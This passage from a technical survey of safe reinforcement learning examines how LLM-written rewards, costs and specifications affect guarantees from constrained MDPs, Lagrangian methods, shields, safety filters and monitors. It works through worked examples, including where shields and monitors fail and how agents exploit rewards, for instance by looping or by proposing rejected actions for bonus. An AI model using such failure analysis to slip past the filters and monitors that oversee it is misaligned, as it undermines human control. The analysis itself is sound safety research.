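The assumption is easy to enforce, because code can clip F to the permitted range, but the guarantee is weak. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the permitted loss is 20. If the task's only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, no policy can lose more than 1, so the bound adds no information. To limit the loss to 0.1 in such a task, the designer would have to keep the term below 0.0005 per step, where it would hardly guide the agent. If the task can give a reward of up to 1 at every step, the largest possible return is 100, and a loss of 20 is at least a meaningful limit.

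We can't improve the bound much without knowing more about F. Suppose an agent must choose between two rooms and can never leave the one it enters. Room A gives a reward of 0.19 per step and room B gives none, so with γ = 0.99 their values are 19 and 0. Now let an LLM-written term subtract 0.1 per step in A and add 0.1 per step in B. The shaped values are 9 and 10, so the agent picks B and loses 19 in value, close to the bound of 20.

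Splitting F into a potential-based part and a remainder can tighten the bound, because the potential-based part doesn't affect the ranking of policies and ε only needs to cover the remainder. A large term that is nearly a difference of potentials may therefore be safer than a small one that isn't. In a task that never ends, a constant reward per step has potential form. A bonus between 0 and 0.1 is a constant 0.05 plus a remainder of at most 0.05 in size, so splitting it halves the bound from 20 to 10. In a task that can end, the same constant rewards the agent for each step it delays finishing.

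## Theorems on constraints and penalties: when a cost budget still holds

A reward program of no special form can take a lot of task return away from the agent. It can't push an exactly solved constrained MDP over its cost budget. Write J_C(π) for the expected discounted cost of policy π, and d for the budget. The problem is to

maximise J(π; R) over all policies π with J_C(π) ≤ d.

In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), the costs and limits define the feasible set, which contains every policy within budget, and the reward R determines which policy in that set is best. The feasible set does not depend on R, so even if an LLM rewrites R completely, the same policies remain within budget, and an exact solver for the new objective still returns one of them.

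The constrained optimum may be a useless policy, because the budget limits cost but doesn't ensure that the policy completes the task. Adding a large enough bonus for each action that a deterministic policy takes can make any such policy in the feasible set the constrained optimum, even if it steps back and forth in the column forever.

### The Lagrangian

Solvers usually turn the budget into a price. The Lagrangian of the problem is

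L(π, λ) = J(π; R) − λ (J_C(π) − d),

where the multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the price of one unit of cost. For a fixed λ, maximising L over policies is an ordinary MDP with reward R − λc. The maximum can't be lower than the best return within budget, because a policy within budget loses nothing from the second term. Each λ therefore gives an upper bound on the constrained optimum, and the dual problem is to find the λ with the lowest bound.

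Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the lowest bound equals the constrained optimum if the rewards and costs are bounded and some policy costs strictly less than the budget. The second condition is known as Slater's condition. Their proof describes a policy by its occupancy measure,

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a),

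which is the discounted share of time that the agent spends taking action a in state s. Return and cost are both weighted sums of ρ. For any two policies there is also a third whose occupancy measure is exactly halfway between theirs, or at any other point between them. The CMDP is therefore a linear programme over ρ, and the reward appears only in its objective.

The best multiplier, λ*, measures how fast the best return would rise if the designer loosened the budget slightly. Unlike the feasible set, λ* depends on the reward.

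### Why a fixed weight can fail

Many designers skip the dual problem, choose a weight w once, and train on R − wc. Suppose the budget is 0, the weight is 3, and the agent can choose between policies A and B. An LLM then adds a bonus worth 2 to policy B.

| Policy | Return | Cost | Score at weight 3 | Score with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 12 | 1 | 9 | 11 |

With the bonus added, training selects policy B, which exceeds the budget, instead of policy A. The program raises no error because the budget of 0 does not appear in R − wc. The main complaint Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) make about fixed penalties in deep learning, in *Position*, is that a weight sets a trade-off instead of a level, so there is no stated level to check the result against. A designer who logs cost separately and compares it with the budget will see the breach.

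The weight has to exceed the extra return that policy B offers per unit of cost. That was 2 before the bonus and is 4 after it, so a weight of 5 would restore policy A. A Lagrangian method finds such a weight by repeating the update

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C(π) − d))

with a step size η. Start at λ = 3 with η = 0.4. Policy B overspends by 1 in each round, so λ rises to 3.4, 3.8 and then 4.2, at which point policy A wins by 10 to 9.8. Policy A spends exactly the budget, so λ stays at 4.2. This only works if the updates continue after the LLM has changed the reward. A multiplier that somebody learned earlier and then froze is just another fixed weight.

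In experiments, fixed penalty weights control the constrained quantity poorly. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) limited the average motor torque of six simulated robots to 25%. With a weight of 0.1, four robots stayed between 13% and 17%, but the swimmer and the humanoid exceeded the limit, at 32.8% and 28.5%. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 weights across six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest gave an average of 54% or less, and the six largest gave 75% or more. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a Lagrangian method, 15 reached the target. A finer search might have found a working weight, as they acknowledge, but the designer would have to repeat that search whenever the reward changed.

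### A weight that is large enough for any reward

A designer can also choose a fixed weight large enough to keep the cost within budget for every permitted reward. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) penalises only the part of the cost above the budget, and gives a theorem that the penalised and constrained problems have the same solutions if the weight is at least the largest optimal multiplier. The weight should be strictly larger than that multiplier, because in the original example a weight of exactly 2 gives policies A and B the same score, so a solver might return either.

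The remaining question is how large λ* can get. Suppose some policy costs φ less than the budget. Its Lagrangian at λ* is its return plus λ*φ, which can't exceed the constrained optimum, so

λ* ≤ (best return within budget − return of that policy) / φ.

*A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) states this bound as 1/φ for its scale of returns. If code clips the amended reward to between 0 and 1 at each step and γ is 0.99, no return exceeds 100. With φ = 0.5, any weight above 200 is enough, whatever reward program the LLM writes. The designer needs the clip and one policy with a known margin.

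*CSPO* (2026) warns that large penalty weights make gradient estimates noisier and can lead to overly conservative behaviour. If the penalty applies to all cost instead of only the excess over the budget, a large weight also discourages the agent from incurring cost that the budget allows.

*CSPO* notes that a smooth penalty, such as the square of the excess, typically matches the constrained problem only as its coefficient goes to infinity. Suppose the agent chooses policy B with probability p, and we subtract kp² for the overspend. The score 10 + 2p − kp² is highest at p = 1/k, which is above 0 for every finite k. The LLM's bonus raises the coefficient of p from 2 to 4, which doubles the violation to 2/k.

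### When re-solving is not enough

Finding the right multiplier doesn't always produce the right policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a base and two sites. From the base the agent can go to either site, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the problem exactly.

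No fixed weighting of the three rewards reliably produces that policy. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, and a deterministic agent at the base always leaves for the same site, so it neglects the other. When all the weights are equal, every policy is optimal, so a solver may return an incorrect one.

Their remedy is to keep updating the multipliers after deployment, with the agent's policy depending on their current values. When a site falls behind, its multiplier rises and the agent goes there. They prove that the run meets every requirement in the long term with probability one, provided that a strictly feasible policy exists, rewards are bounded and estimates are unbiased. The guarantee holds only while the updates continue, so an engineer who exports a trained network without the multiplier code may export a policy that breaks the budget.

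Caps on the multiplier cause a different problem. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) describes training LLM agents to complete tasks within stated budgets for tokens, tool calls or steps. One method, Rate, maximises success subject to a limit on how often the agent overspends at each budget. Another, Dual, subtracts a penalty for the size of the overspend from the objective. In theory, this change is harmless because it leaves the constraints, and therefore the feasible set, unchanged.

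In training, though, both methods cap the total penalty at 1, which is also the reward for success. An agent that succeeds over budget therefore never scores below one that fails within budget. If an agent can finish a task only by going over budget, no permitted penalty gives it a reason to stop. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that their capped updates don't guarantee the target rate and that a strict budget still needs a cutoff. The best compliance generally came from a cruder rule that gives every over-budget run a fixed score of −1, which fits the theory because every within-budget run scores higher than that. An LLM-written bonus larger than the gap between those scores could reverse their order.

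### When the LLM writes the cost

An LLM-written cost changes the feasible set, so the argument that the budget holds under a new reward no longer applies. The effect on the budget guarantee depends on whether the LLM adds a constraint, replaces a cost or shapes one.

An added constraint can only remove policies from the feasible set, so any policy left in it still meets the old budget, but the set may be empty. Suppose the LLM adds a second safety cost to the example, also with a budget of 0, and policy A incurs 1 unit of it while policy B incurs none. Neither policy, nor any random mixture of the two, now meets both budgets. A linear-programme solver reports that the problem is infeasible. In a Lagrangian method the multipliers keep growing, which Ramirez and colleagues consider a useful diagnostic, although a cap on the multipliers would hide it. If both costs instead have fixed penalty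 weights of 3, training gives no warning. Policy A scores 7 and policy B scores 9, so adding the second cost makes training return policy B, which exceeds the original safety budget.

When an LLM replaces the true cost c with its own version ĉ, the solver keeps ĉ within budget. If the two differ by at most ε at every step, their discounted totals differ by at most ε/(1 − γ), so

J_C(π) ≤ d + ε/(1 − γ).

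The bound of ε/(1 − γ) is half the bound for an arbitrary reward term, because it concerns one policy's total rather than a comparison between two policies. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the true cost can exceed the budget by as much as 1, which may be tolerable if the budget is 25 but not if it is 0.05. A designer who knows ε can subtract ε/(1 − γ) from the budget before solving, provided some policy still fits within the tighter budget. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) also tightens the constraint, to allow for the error of a learning algorithm.

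Because ε is the worst error, not the average, a single mistake can greatly weaken the guarantee. If the LLM's program misses one dangerous state, with a true cost of 1 and a written cost of 0, then ε is 1 and the permitted excess is 100. Accuracy elsewhere doesn't help much, because the solver maximizes return while keeping the written cost low, and so tends to favor dangerous states that offer high return at a written cost of 0.

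Overestimating the cost doesn't break the budget guarantee, because if ĉ is at least c everywhere, a policy that keeps ĉ within budget also keeps c within budget. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) aims for this by instructing an LLM to write a cost function that is stricter than the stated constraint and also marks states near the unsafe ones. The paper warns that the LLM's direct output may be unreliable and adds a feedback step. The guarantee requires ĉ ≥ c in every state the policy can reach, and instructing the LLM to be conservative doesn't prove this.

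### Potentials in the cost and in the reward

Adding a potential-based term to the cost looks safe, because it changes every policy's total by the same amount. But a budget compares that total with a fixed number. By the same cancellation as for rewards, the shaped cost of a policy is J_C(π) − E[Φ(s₀)], so the shaped constraint is equivalent to

J_C(π) ≤ d + E[Φ(s₀)].

The earlier column with slips has a budget of 0.05. If an LLM scores the danger of the starting cell at 0.3 and the potential is zero when a run ends, the real budget rises to 0.35. The agent may then fall in 35 runs out of 100 instead of 5, while the logged cost stays at or below 0.05.

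Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019) shaped a cost in this way in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. An automaton tracked how close the agent was to a violation, and a potential between 0 and 1 rose as the expected time to the next violation fell. The shaping added cost when the agent approached a violation and subtracted it when the agent retreated. The cost limit in the Safety Gym environments was 25, so a shift of at most the shaping coefficient may not have mattered much, and they reported the environments' own violation counts. Since they re-estimated the potential between episodes, any such shift would also have drifted during training.

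The designer can restore the original constraint by subtracting E[Φ(s₀)] from the budget, or by using the shaped cost only to train the policy and the original cost to update the multiplier. Tessler and colleagues used the second method with a different substitute cost. If the cost has a fixed weight w, neither repair is necessary, because the shaped cost acts like a reward potential of −wΦ and is not compared with a budget.

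Adding a potential-based shaping term to the reward doesn't change which policy is best within the budget, because the feasible set doesn't depend on the reward and every policy's return shifts by the same amount. Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, state this as a corollary of the 1999 theorem. It needs the stronger fact that shaping preserves the ranking of all policies, since the constrained optimum is often not optimal for the unconstrained problem. The earlier conditions on final states and bookkeeping still apply. The shaping term also leaves λ* unchanged, so a fixed weight that worked before will still work.

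### Single runs, training and approximate solvers

Because a CMDP limits only an average, an agent can stay within a budget of 10 tool calls by using 2 calls in 60% of its runs and 22 in the other 40%. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) treats a limit on the probability of a violation as a separate kind of constraint, and Lamb and colleagues chose that kind because a limit on the average allows such overruns. They also set a separate constraint for each budget, because an agent could otherwise overspend on tight budgets and compensate on generous ones. If costs are never negative, keeping the average within budget still ensures that at most one run in ten reaches ten times the budget.

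A limit on every run requires the agent to track its remaining budget. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) defines, for each state and action, the smallest remaining budget from which the agent can be certain of staying within the limit. The feasible policies are those that never take an action whose minimum exceeds the remaining budget, a rule that is close to a shield.

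The theorem also covers only the policy at the end of training, so the agent may exceed the cost budget many times before then. Berducci and Grosu test each candidate policy before the agent uses it. They estimate its cost from runs of the current policy, reweighted by how likely the candidate would be to take the same actions. They accept the candidate only if a statistical upper bound on that cost is no higher than the current policy's estimated cost. The test doesn't use the reward, so it also applies to a candidate trained on an LLM's reward program. On a pole-balancing task with a badly chosen learning rate, ordinary training produced large swings in cost, while their method lowered it steadily.

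The stated confidence is 1 − δ per update, with δ = 0.05 in the experiment, and the bound assumes that the averaged cost estimates are normally distributed. The algorithm can test several candidates on the same data until one passes, so the chance of accepting a worse policy can exceed δ. The chance of accepting at least one worse policy also grows with the number of updates.

Finally, deep reinforcement learning doesn't solve CMDPs exactly. Tessler and colleagues proved that their method converges to a policy within budget if every local minimum of the cost is within budget, which is hard to verify for a neural network. In their torque experiments, the method ended slightly above the 25% limit on three of the six robots, at 25.2%, 26% and 26.7%. Small policy errors can also accumulate over time. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network's action probabilities are within ε of the ideal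 policy's in every state, its occupancy measure can still be off by ε/(1 − γ). If each step costs up to 1, the total cost can then be off by ε/(1 − γ)², which is 10 when ε is 0.001 and γ is 0.99.

A reward bonus for risky behaviour raises the multiplier that the solver has to find, and the solver may stop before reaching it or run into a cap. The reward therefore affects whether a trained network ends up in the feasible set, even though the set itself still doesn't depend on the reward.

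## Theorems on shields, safety filters and monitors: safety whatever the learner wants

A learner with a cost budget may stop training before it finds a policy within that budget. A shield checks each proposed action, so the learner doesn't have to learn to stay within the limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought this idea from formal verification to reinforcement learning.

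### Building a shield

One of their examples is a car heading for a cliff, which must slow down long before it reaches the edge. Suppose the car is d cells from the edge and has speed v. At each step the driver lowers the speed by 1, keeps it or raises it by 1, and the car then moves forward by the new speed. It falls if d drops to 0 or below.

The shield's model here is the rule of motion. The shield's specification is an automaton, a simple machine that reads the run step by step and has some states marked as safe. "Never go over the edge" needs only two automaton states. Alshiekh and colleagues mention a rule that a valve, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds, which needs an automaton that counts the seconds. Pairing each model state with each automaton state turns any such rule into a set of forbidden pairs.

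The algorithm then finds the winning states, from which the agent can avoid the forbidden ones forever. It starts with every state that isn't forbidden and repeatedly removes any state in which every action might lead out of the set. For a car at speed 4, the smallest distance still in the set rises from 1 cell to 4, then 6, then 7. It stops there because braking from speed 4 takes 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 cells. In general, a state is winning if d > v(v − 1)/2.

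The shield allows an action only if every possible next state is winning. At speed 3 and 7 cells from the edge, the driver may brake or keep the speed, but not accelerate. From there, a driver who always picks the fastest allowed speed stops one cell short of the edge.

### Why the reward drops out

Let W be the set of winning states, and suppose the run starts in W. From every state in W, at least one action keeps every possible next state in W, because otherwise the algorithm would have removed that state. The shield executes only such actions, so the next state is also in W. By induction, the run never reaches a forbidden state.

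This argument doesn't depend on the reward or the policy, so it holds under any amended reward and for a random policy, a half-trained network or an LLM that picks each action. It also holds from the first step of training, whereas the budget guarantee covers only the final policy that an exact solver returns.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) calls this property strong safety, meaning that the shield turns every policy into a safe one. The classical shield also has strong permissiveness, meaning it leaves every safe policy unchanged. If an action might lead out of W, no later choice can rule out a violation, so a policy that is certain to be safe never takes that action.

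### What the proof assumes

The model must include every transition the environment can make, though it may also include some that never happen. Their probabilities don't matter. If the brakes sometimes fail on a wet road and the model omits this, the shield will let the car go at speed 4 when it is 7 cells from the edge, where a single brake failure sends it over.

The specification must express the intended rule, and the experiments on LLM-written specifications show how often it doesn't.

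The shield must also identify the current state correctly. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* presents TempestPy, a Python library in which the user normally writes a function that translates each observation into the model's variables. If this function returns speed 3 when the car's speed is 4, the shield allows the driver to maintain speed at 7 cells, and the car can no longer stop in time. For its own grid worlds, the library generates the model from the environment's definition, so nobody has to write the model or the translation by hand, but a chemical plant or an office network has no such definition.

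The run must start in a winning state, since from 5 cells at speed 4 no action can save the car. Every action that could cause a violation must also pass through the shield. This last condition is a particular concern for guards around LLM agents, because the agents often have several ways to produce the same effect.

The shield's log may not show a wrong model or a sensing error, because the log is based on the same model and sensor readings. An auditor needs a separate measurement, such as one from a collision sensor, to detect these errors.

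### The best policy behind a filter

Engineers often expect a safety filter to reduce performance. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved that a perfect one doesn't reduce the best achievable return. Let Ω* be the largest set of states in which some policy can keep the system safe forever, the counterpart of W. Let A_safe(s) contain the actions that are certain to keep the system in Ω*. A perfect filter φ satisfies two conditions in every state s of Ω*:

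φ(s, a) is in A_safe(s) for every action a, and φ(s, a) = a whenever a is in A_safe(s).

The filtered MDP is the environment as the learner sees it through the filter. When the learner proposes action a in state s, the next state is drawn from P(s' | s, φ(s, a)) and the reward is r(s, φ(s, a)). Under the theorem, the system stays in Ω* throughout training, and algorithms that converge on ordinary discounted MDPs also converge on the filtered MDP under their usual conditions. In addition, if a policy's return is within ε of the best in the filtered MDP, then running that policy through the same filter gives a return within ε of the best safe policy's.

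The proof of the last claim compares two value-iteration updates:

filtered: max over all a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ Σ P(s' | s, φ(s, a)) V(s') ]

safe: max over a in A_safe(s) of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s' | s, a) V(s') ]

The first condition keeps φ(s, a) in A_safe(s) for every action a, and the second ensures that φ(s, a) reaches every member of that set, so the two maxima are equal. Since each update has only one fixed point, the optimal values are equal too. A learned policy also earns the same return in the filtered MDP as its filtered actions earn in the original one, because both produce the same states and rewards.

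Oh and colleagues tested the approach in Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark of simulated robots. A small car had to reach a goal among four pillars, or follow a circle as fast as possible, without touching the surrounding wall. They trained soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm, with two different filters and with none, and compared it with constrained policy optimization (CPO), a budget-based method. They ran each method five times.

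Computing a perfect filter exactly becomes impractical beyond about six state dimensions. These tasks have 40 and 72 observation dimensions, so both filters used a learned fallback policy and a learned safety estimate. The rollout filter simulated each proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the car could come to a safe stop. The value-based filter relied on the learned safety estimate alone.

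The rollout filter had no violations in 100,000 training steps on the goal task or 150,000 on the circle task. The value-based filter had some, but fewer than CPO or unfiltered SAC. Final returns with either filter matched or exceeded those of the other methods, and the rollout filter's were clearly the highest on the circle task. However, neither filter was provably perfect in the theorem's sense, so the returns support the theorem only indirectly. The step counts also exclude the 2 million steps needed to train the fallback policy.

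In the theorem, "best" means best under whatever reward the learner receives. A perfect filter in the column keeps the agent out of the pit, but if an LLM-written bonus makes looping more valuable than finishing, the best filtered policy loops. Potential-based shaping avoids this. The filtered MDP is an ordinary discounted MDP, so the theorem of Ng and colleagues applies to it, and a correctly implemented shaping term leaves the best safe policies unchanged.

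Oh and colleagues also assume a bounded reward that doesn't change over time. If an LLM rewrites the reward during training, the agent remains safe, but the convergence result can apply only after the last rewrite.

The reward must also depend on the executed action, not the proposed one. Suppose that in the column γ = 0.9, an LLM-written term adds 0.1 for each move up, and the filter replaces "up" with "down" in the cell below the pit. If the term rewards proposed moves, an agent in the middle cell can propose "up" forever and receive 0.1 at every step, for a return of 1. Going to the goal returns only 0.9, so the best policy never finishes. If the term rewards executed moves, the agent receives the bonus only every second step, for a return of about 0.53, so the best policy goes to the goal.

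Rewarding the agent for the executed action doesn't solve every learning problem. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, point out that the agent may keep proposing a rewarding but unsafe action if the shield wrongly allowed it while still learning, even after the shield starts to reject it. They therefore assign every rejected action a value of 0. Their convergence proof assumes that rewards are never negative, and an LLM-written penalty can easily break that assumption. If every step has a reward of -1, all allowed actions have negative values, so a rejected action looks better than any of them. The agent then proposes only rejected actions and does no useful work, while the backup policy makes every decision and keeps the run safe.

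Most real filters are stricter than the perfect one. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compare filters that allow an action only if a backup manoeuvre could still keep the system safe afterwards. Suppose a car must never stand still on a railway crossing, and its backup manoeuvre is to brake to a halt. Model predictive shielding checks whether the car could take one more step as planned and then brake safely. Near the crossing this check may fail, even though driving straight across is safe. Another filter, gatekeeper, also checks plans that switch to the backup later, so it can find the plan of crossing first and then braking. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the original controller act in every state where model predictive shielding does, and possibly in more.

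The optimality proof still works for a stricter filter if the filter leaves its own outputs unchanged. But the resulting policy is only the best among those the filter permits, and the theorem does not limit how much worse it can be than the best safe policy.

### When some risk is allowed

Requiring that an agent never reach a bad state can be too strict when any action might go wrong. Heck and colleagues found that, in a corridor with slippery cells and a pit, a classical shield allowed only 2% of the choices of an agent trained for reward alone. The obvious way to relax the requirement is to limit the probability of ever reaching a bad state to at most some value ν.

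For any ν strictly between 0 and 1, there is provably a five-state MDP in which no shield has both strong safety and strong permissiveness. In the example for ν = 0.5, a coin toss sends the agent to a left or a right room, and each room offers a harmless action and a risky one that is certain to lead to a bad state.

| Policy | Left room | Right room | Probability of a bad state |
|---|---|---|---|
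| A | risky | harmless | 0.5 |
| B | harmless | risky | 0.5 |
| C | risky | risky | 1 |

Policies A and B are within the limit, so a fully permissive shield must allow the risky action in both rooms. But then it also allows policy C, because it observes only the room the agent has entered, and the probability also depends on what the agent would have done in the other room.

The widely used δ-shields avoid the difficulty by applying a local test. Let V_min(s) be the lowest probability of reaching a bad state that any policy can achieve from s. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows a choice if the lowest achievable probability after that choice is at most twice V_min(s).

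Heck and colleagues give an example with three states in a row. In each of the first two, the agent can accept or avoid an extra 10% chance of immediate failure. The third has an unavoidable 10% chance. V_min is therefore 0.1 in all three states. Accepting the extra risk once raises the lowest achievable probability of failure to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, which passes the test. An agent that accepts it both times reaches a bad state with probability 0.271, although the shield allowed both choices. With 20 such choices, the probability is 0.89. Heck and colleagues prove that for every δ and ν strictly between 0 and 1, the δ-shield fails on some MDP, so δ doesn't correspond to any safety level.

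TempestPy has the same weakness at nonzero thresholds. It allows an action if the lowest risk achievable afterwards is within the threshold, so a threshold of 0.2 would admit all 20 of those choices. The tool's paper states that its shields provably enforce the chosen threshold, but this holds only for each action's risk, not the whole run's. In its test on a slippery cliff, with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the shielded agents had a few violations.

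Heck and colleagues measured the failure in a power-management model. An agent trained for reward alone reached a bad state with probability 0.479. A δ-shield that used differences instead of ratios blocked none of its choices, even when the limit was 0.01.

### Safe shields that allow some risk

Heck and colleagues propose several alternatives. An optimistic shield assumes the agent would have acted as safely as possible on every branch the run didn't take. It allows all safe policies but also allows policy C. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other branches. It is safe but blocks the risky action in both rooms, and in the experiments it was about as restrictive as a classical shield.

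A saturated shield is safe but would become unsafe if it allowed any other policy. One such shield allows the risky action only in the left room, and another only in the right room. To build one from recorded behaviour, the algorithm starts with minimum-risk actions and adds one recorded choice at a time. After each addition, it computes the worst outcome of any policy the enlarged shield allows, and keeps the addition only if that outcome is within ν. The order matters because an early addition can use up the risk that a more useful choice needs.

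In the corridor, with a risk limit of 0.1, a shield built this way during operation allowed 20% of the reward-trained agent's choices and kept the risk at about 0.1. In the power-management model, with a limit of 0.05, it allowed 84% of choices at a risk of 0.047, while the classical shield allowed 77% at no risk. For some cautious agents already within the limit, a δ-shield interfered less.

A shield that allows whatever either of two safe shields allows can be unsafe. For example, combining the left-room and right-room shields this way allows policy C. So two LLM-written exceptions to a guard can be unsafe together even if each passes verification alone. This can't happen with a limit of 0, because every safe shield then keeps the agent in the same winning set. A shield that allows only what both shields allow is safe if it replaces blocked actions with minimum-risk ones. The counterexamples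 cover conflicts between different rules, which are a separate problem.

Updating a shield during a run can fail for the same reason. Suppose the shield initially allows only harmless actions, and adds a risky action as soon as the agent proposes it, provided the enlarged shield would still be safe. It then adds the left room's risky action in runs that enter the left room, and the right room's in runs that enter the right room. Each version of the shield is safe, but policy C can now take a risky action in every run. The shield of Heck and colleagues therefore blocks a new choice the first time and can allow it only from the next episode.

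Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, get around the impossibility result by requiring more information from the agent. The agent has a risk budget y, initially ν. When it picks an action, it also assigns a budget y'(s') to each possible next state, subject to

Σ P(s' | s, a) y'(s') ≤ y and y'(s') ≥ V_min(s').

A bad state has V_min = 1, so it needs a budget of 1. The expected budget never rises above ν, so the probability of reaching a bad state can't exceed ν. Policy A assigns 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, an average of 0.5. Policy C would need 1 for both. The method excludes no safe policy when the minimum risks are exact, but the agent has to commit to budgets for branches it may never visit. An LLM agent that only names its next action doesn't do this.

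Goodall and Belardinelli use a simpler rule. At step t, the shield accepts the agent's action only if taking it and then following a backup policy has a risk below an allowance ε_t. The allowances add up to at most the total limit ε. On four small tasks with known dynamics, this rule earned higher returns than the budget method, for example 26.3 against 19.0 on one grid world.

Their theorem states that the total risk stays within ε if the backup policy's risk from the start is also below ε. But this doesn't count the starting risk against ε. Let ε = 0.05, with an allowance of 0.025 for each of two steps, and suppose the first step has an unavoidable risk of 0.04. The shield rejects the agent's action and uses the backup policy, but the run still fails with probability 0.04. If the run survives, the agent can take an action with a risk of 0.024, which passes the second check. The total risk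 is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.024, or about 0.063, which exceeds ε. To repair the guarantee, the designer can subtract the starting risk from ε before dividing the rest between the steps.

### Shields from learned models

All these calculations require a model of the risks, and in many applications nobody has one. The simplest solution is to estimate each transition probability from data and treat the estimates as exact. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that shields built this way from small or moderate samples often failed to meet the required safety level.

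Their own method computes a confidence interval for every transition probability and builds a shield that is safe for the worst values in those intervals. With 95% confidence, all the intervals contain the true probabilities, and the shield then keeps the risk within the limit for every policy that complies with it. In the remaining 5% of cases, the theorem gives no bound on the risk.

The intervals can be wide because the 5% chance of error is shared among all of them. If the model has 1,000 possible transitions, each interval needs a confidence of 99.995%. A transition that never occurred in 100 trials could still have a probability of up to about 10%. After 20,000 trials without one, that limit falls to about 0.05%.

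Sampling cannot prove that a transition is impossible, so the designer must know which transitions are possible, or know a minimum probability for those that are. The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair. With too few samples, the intervals in one version of Pac-Man were so wide that no shield could meet the limit. With more samples, the shields became less restrictive and returns approached those obtained with a shield built on the true model. The measured safety rates met the requirement, but each evaluation had only 15 episodes, so for strict limits the proof is stronger evidence than the measurements.

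The samples came from a simulator that could run every action in every state, including dangerous ones. If an LLM wrote that simulator, the 95% confidence applies to the simulated world, and taking more samples doesn't make the simulator more accurate.

Goodall and Belardinelli also estimate the model from visits. Their sufficient number of visits to each state and action grows in proportion to

(H/ε')² |S| log(|A||S|/δ),

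where H is the number of steps within which danger must become detectable, ε' is the permitted model error over that horizon, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. With H = 10, ε' = 0.001, 100 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.01, this is about 100 billion visits, ignoring constant factors. Their experiments usually reached the target safety level anyway, but the guarantee doesn't cover the visits needed to build the model.

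*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) presents a shield for continuous systems. The method learns the dynamics with Gaussian processes, statistical models that attach an error estimate to each prediction. The shield accepts an action if a backup controller would probably return the system to a known safe region within N steps, allowing for that error. The risks allowed at each step again add up to ε. Here the simple sum is correct because the run starts in a region where the backup controller has no risk.

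The guarantee holds only once the error estimates are well calibrated. The data come from the shielded agent's own runs, so the method needs no separate exploration of dangerous states. But the designer must supply the backup controller and a region that this controller provably never leaves under any disturbance. That is a strong claim about the real dynamics, and the learned model doesn't verify it.

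### What a monitor can't enforce

A monitor can enforce some rules without a model of the environment. For example, it can enforce "never send a message after reading a private file" by recording what the agent has read and blocking the send. This works because the violation is itself an action that the monitor can block. In the cliff example, blocking only moves over the edge is not enough, because the car could still reach speed 4 at 4 cells from the edge, and from there it falls whatever the driver does.

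Enforcing a safety property relies on every violation having a definite first moment. Before each action, the monitor checks whether the run could still satisfy the property afterwards. If the monitor blocks every action that fails this check, and an acceptable alternative always exists, no violation can occur.

Any monitor that guarantees a liveness property, such as "eventually reach the goal", will alter some runs that would have reached the goal unaided, even if it has a perfect model. To guarantee the goal, the monitor must intervene at some point against an agent that loops forever, say after n moves. Another agent could make the same n moves and then go straight to the goal. The history is the same in both cases, so the monitor intervenes against the second agent too.

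A monitor that has a model and control of the actions can still take over after n moves and steer the agent to the goal, which amounts to imposing a deadline. With a deadline of ten moves in the column, a shield allows a move only if the agent can still reach the goal in the moves that remain. An agent that loops between the lowest inner cell and the middle one is back in the lowest cell after eight moves. Another move up would leave it two moves from the goal with one move left, so the shield blocks that move and the agent reaches the goal on its ninth.

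In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli used a rule of this kind in the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine had to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The automaton needed 31 states to count the steps. A neural network modeled the submarine's dynamics, so the guarantee depended on the network's accuracy. The submarine rarely failed to surface in time, but the method didn't guarantee that it always would.

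## Theorems on planners: valid plans, optimal plans and bounded loss

A monitor that guarantees the goal has to interrupt some runs that would have reached it anyway. A planner avoids this by searching a model for a complete sequence of actions before executing any of them. Theorems about planners give three separate guarantees. A plan is valid if every action is legal when its turn comes and the last one leads to a goal state. A search is complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. The third guarantee is that the plan is optimal, or that its cost is at most w times the minimum. An LLM-written heuristic can't affect validity, but it can break completeness in one specific way, and a single wrong number from it can break optimality.

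### Valid plans

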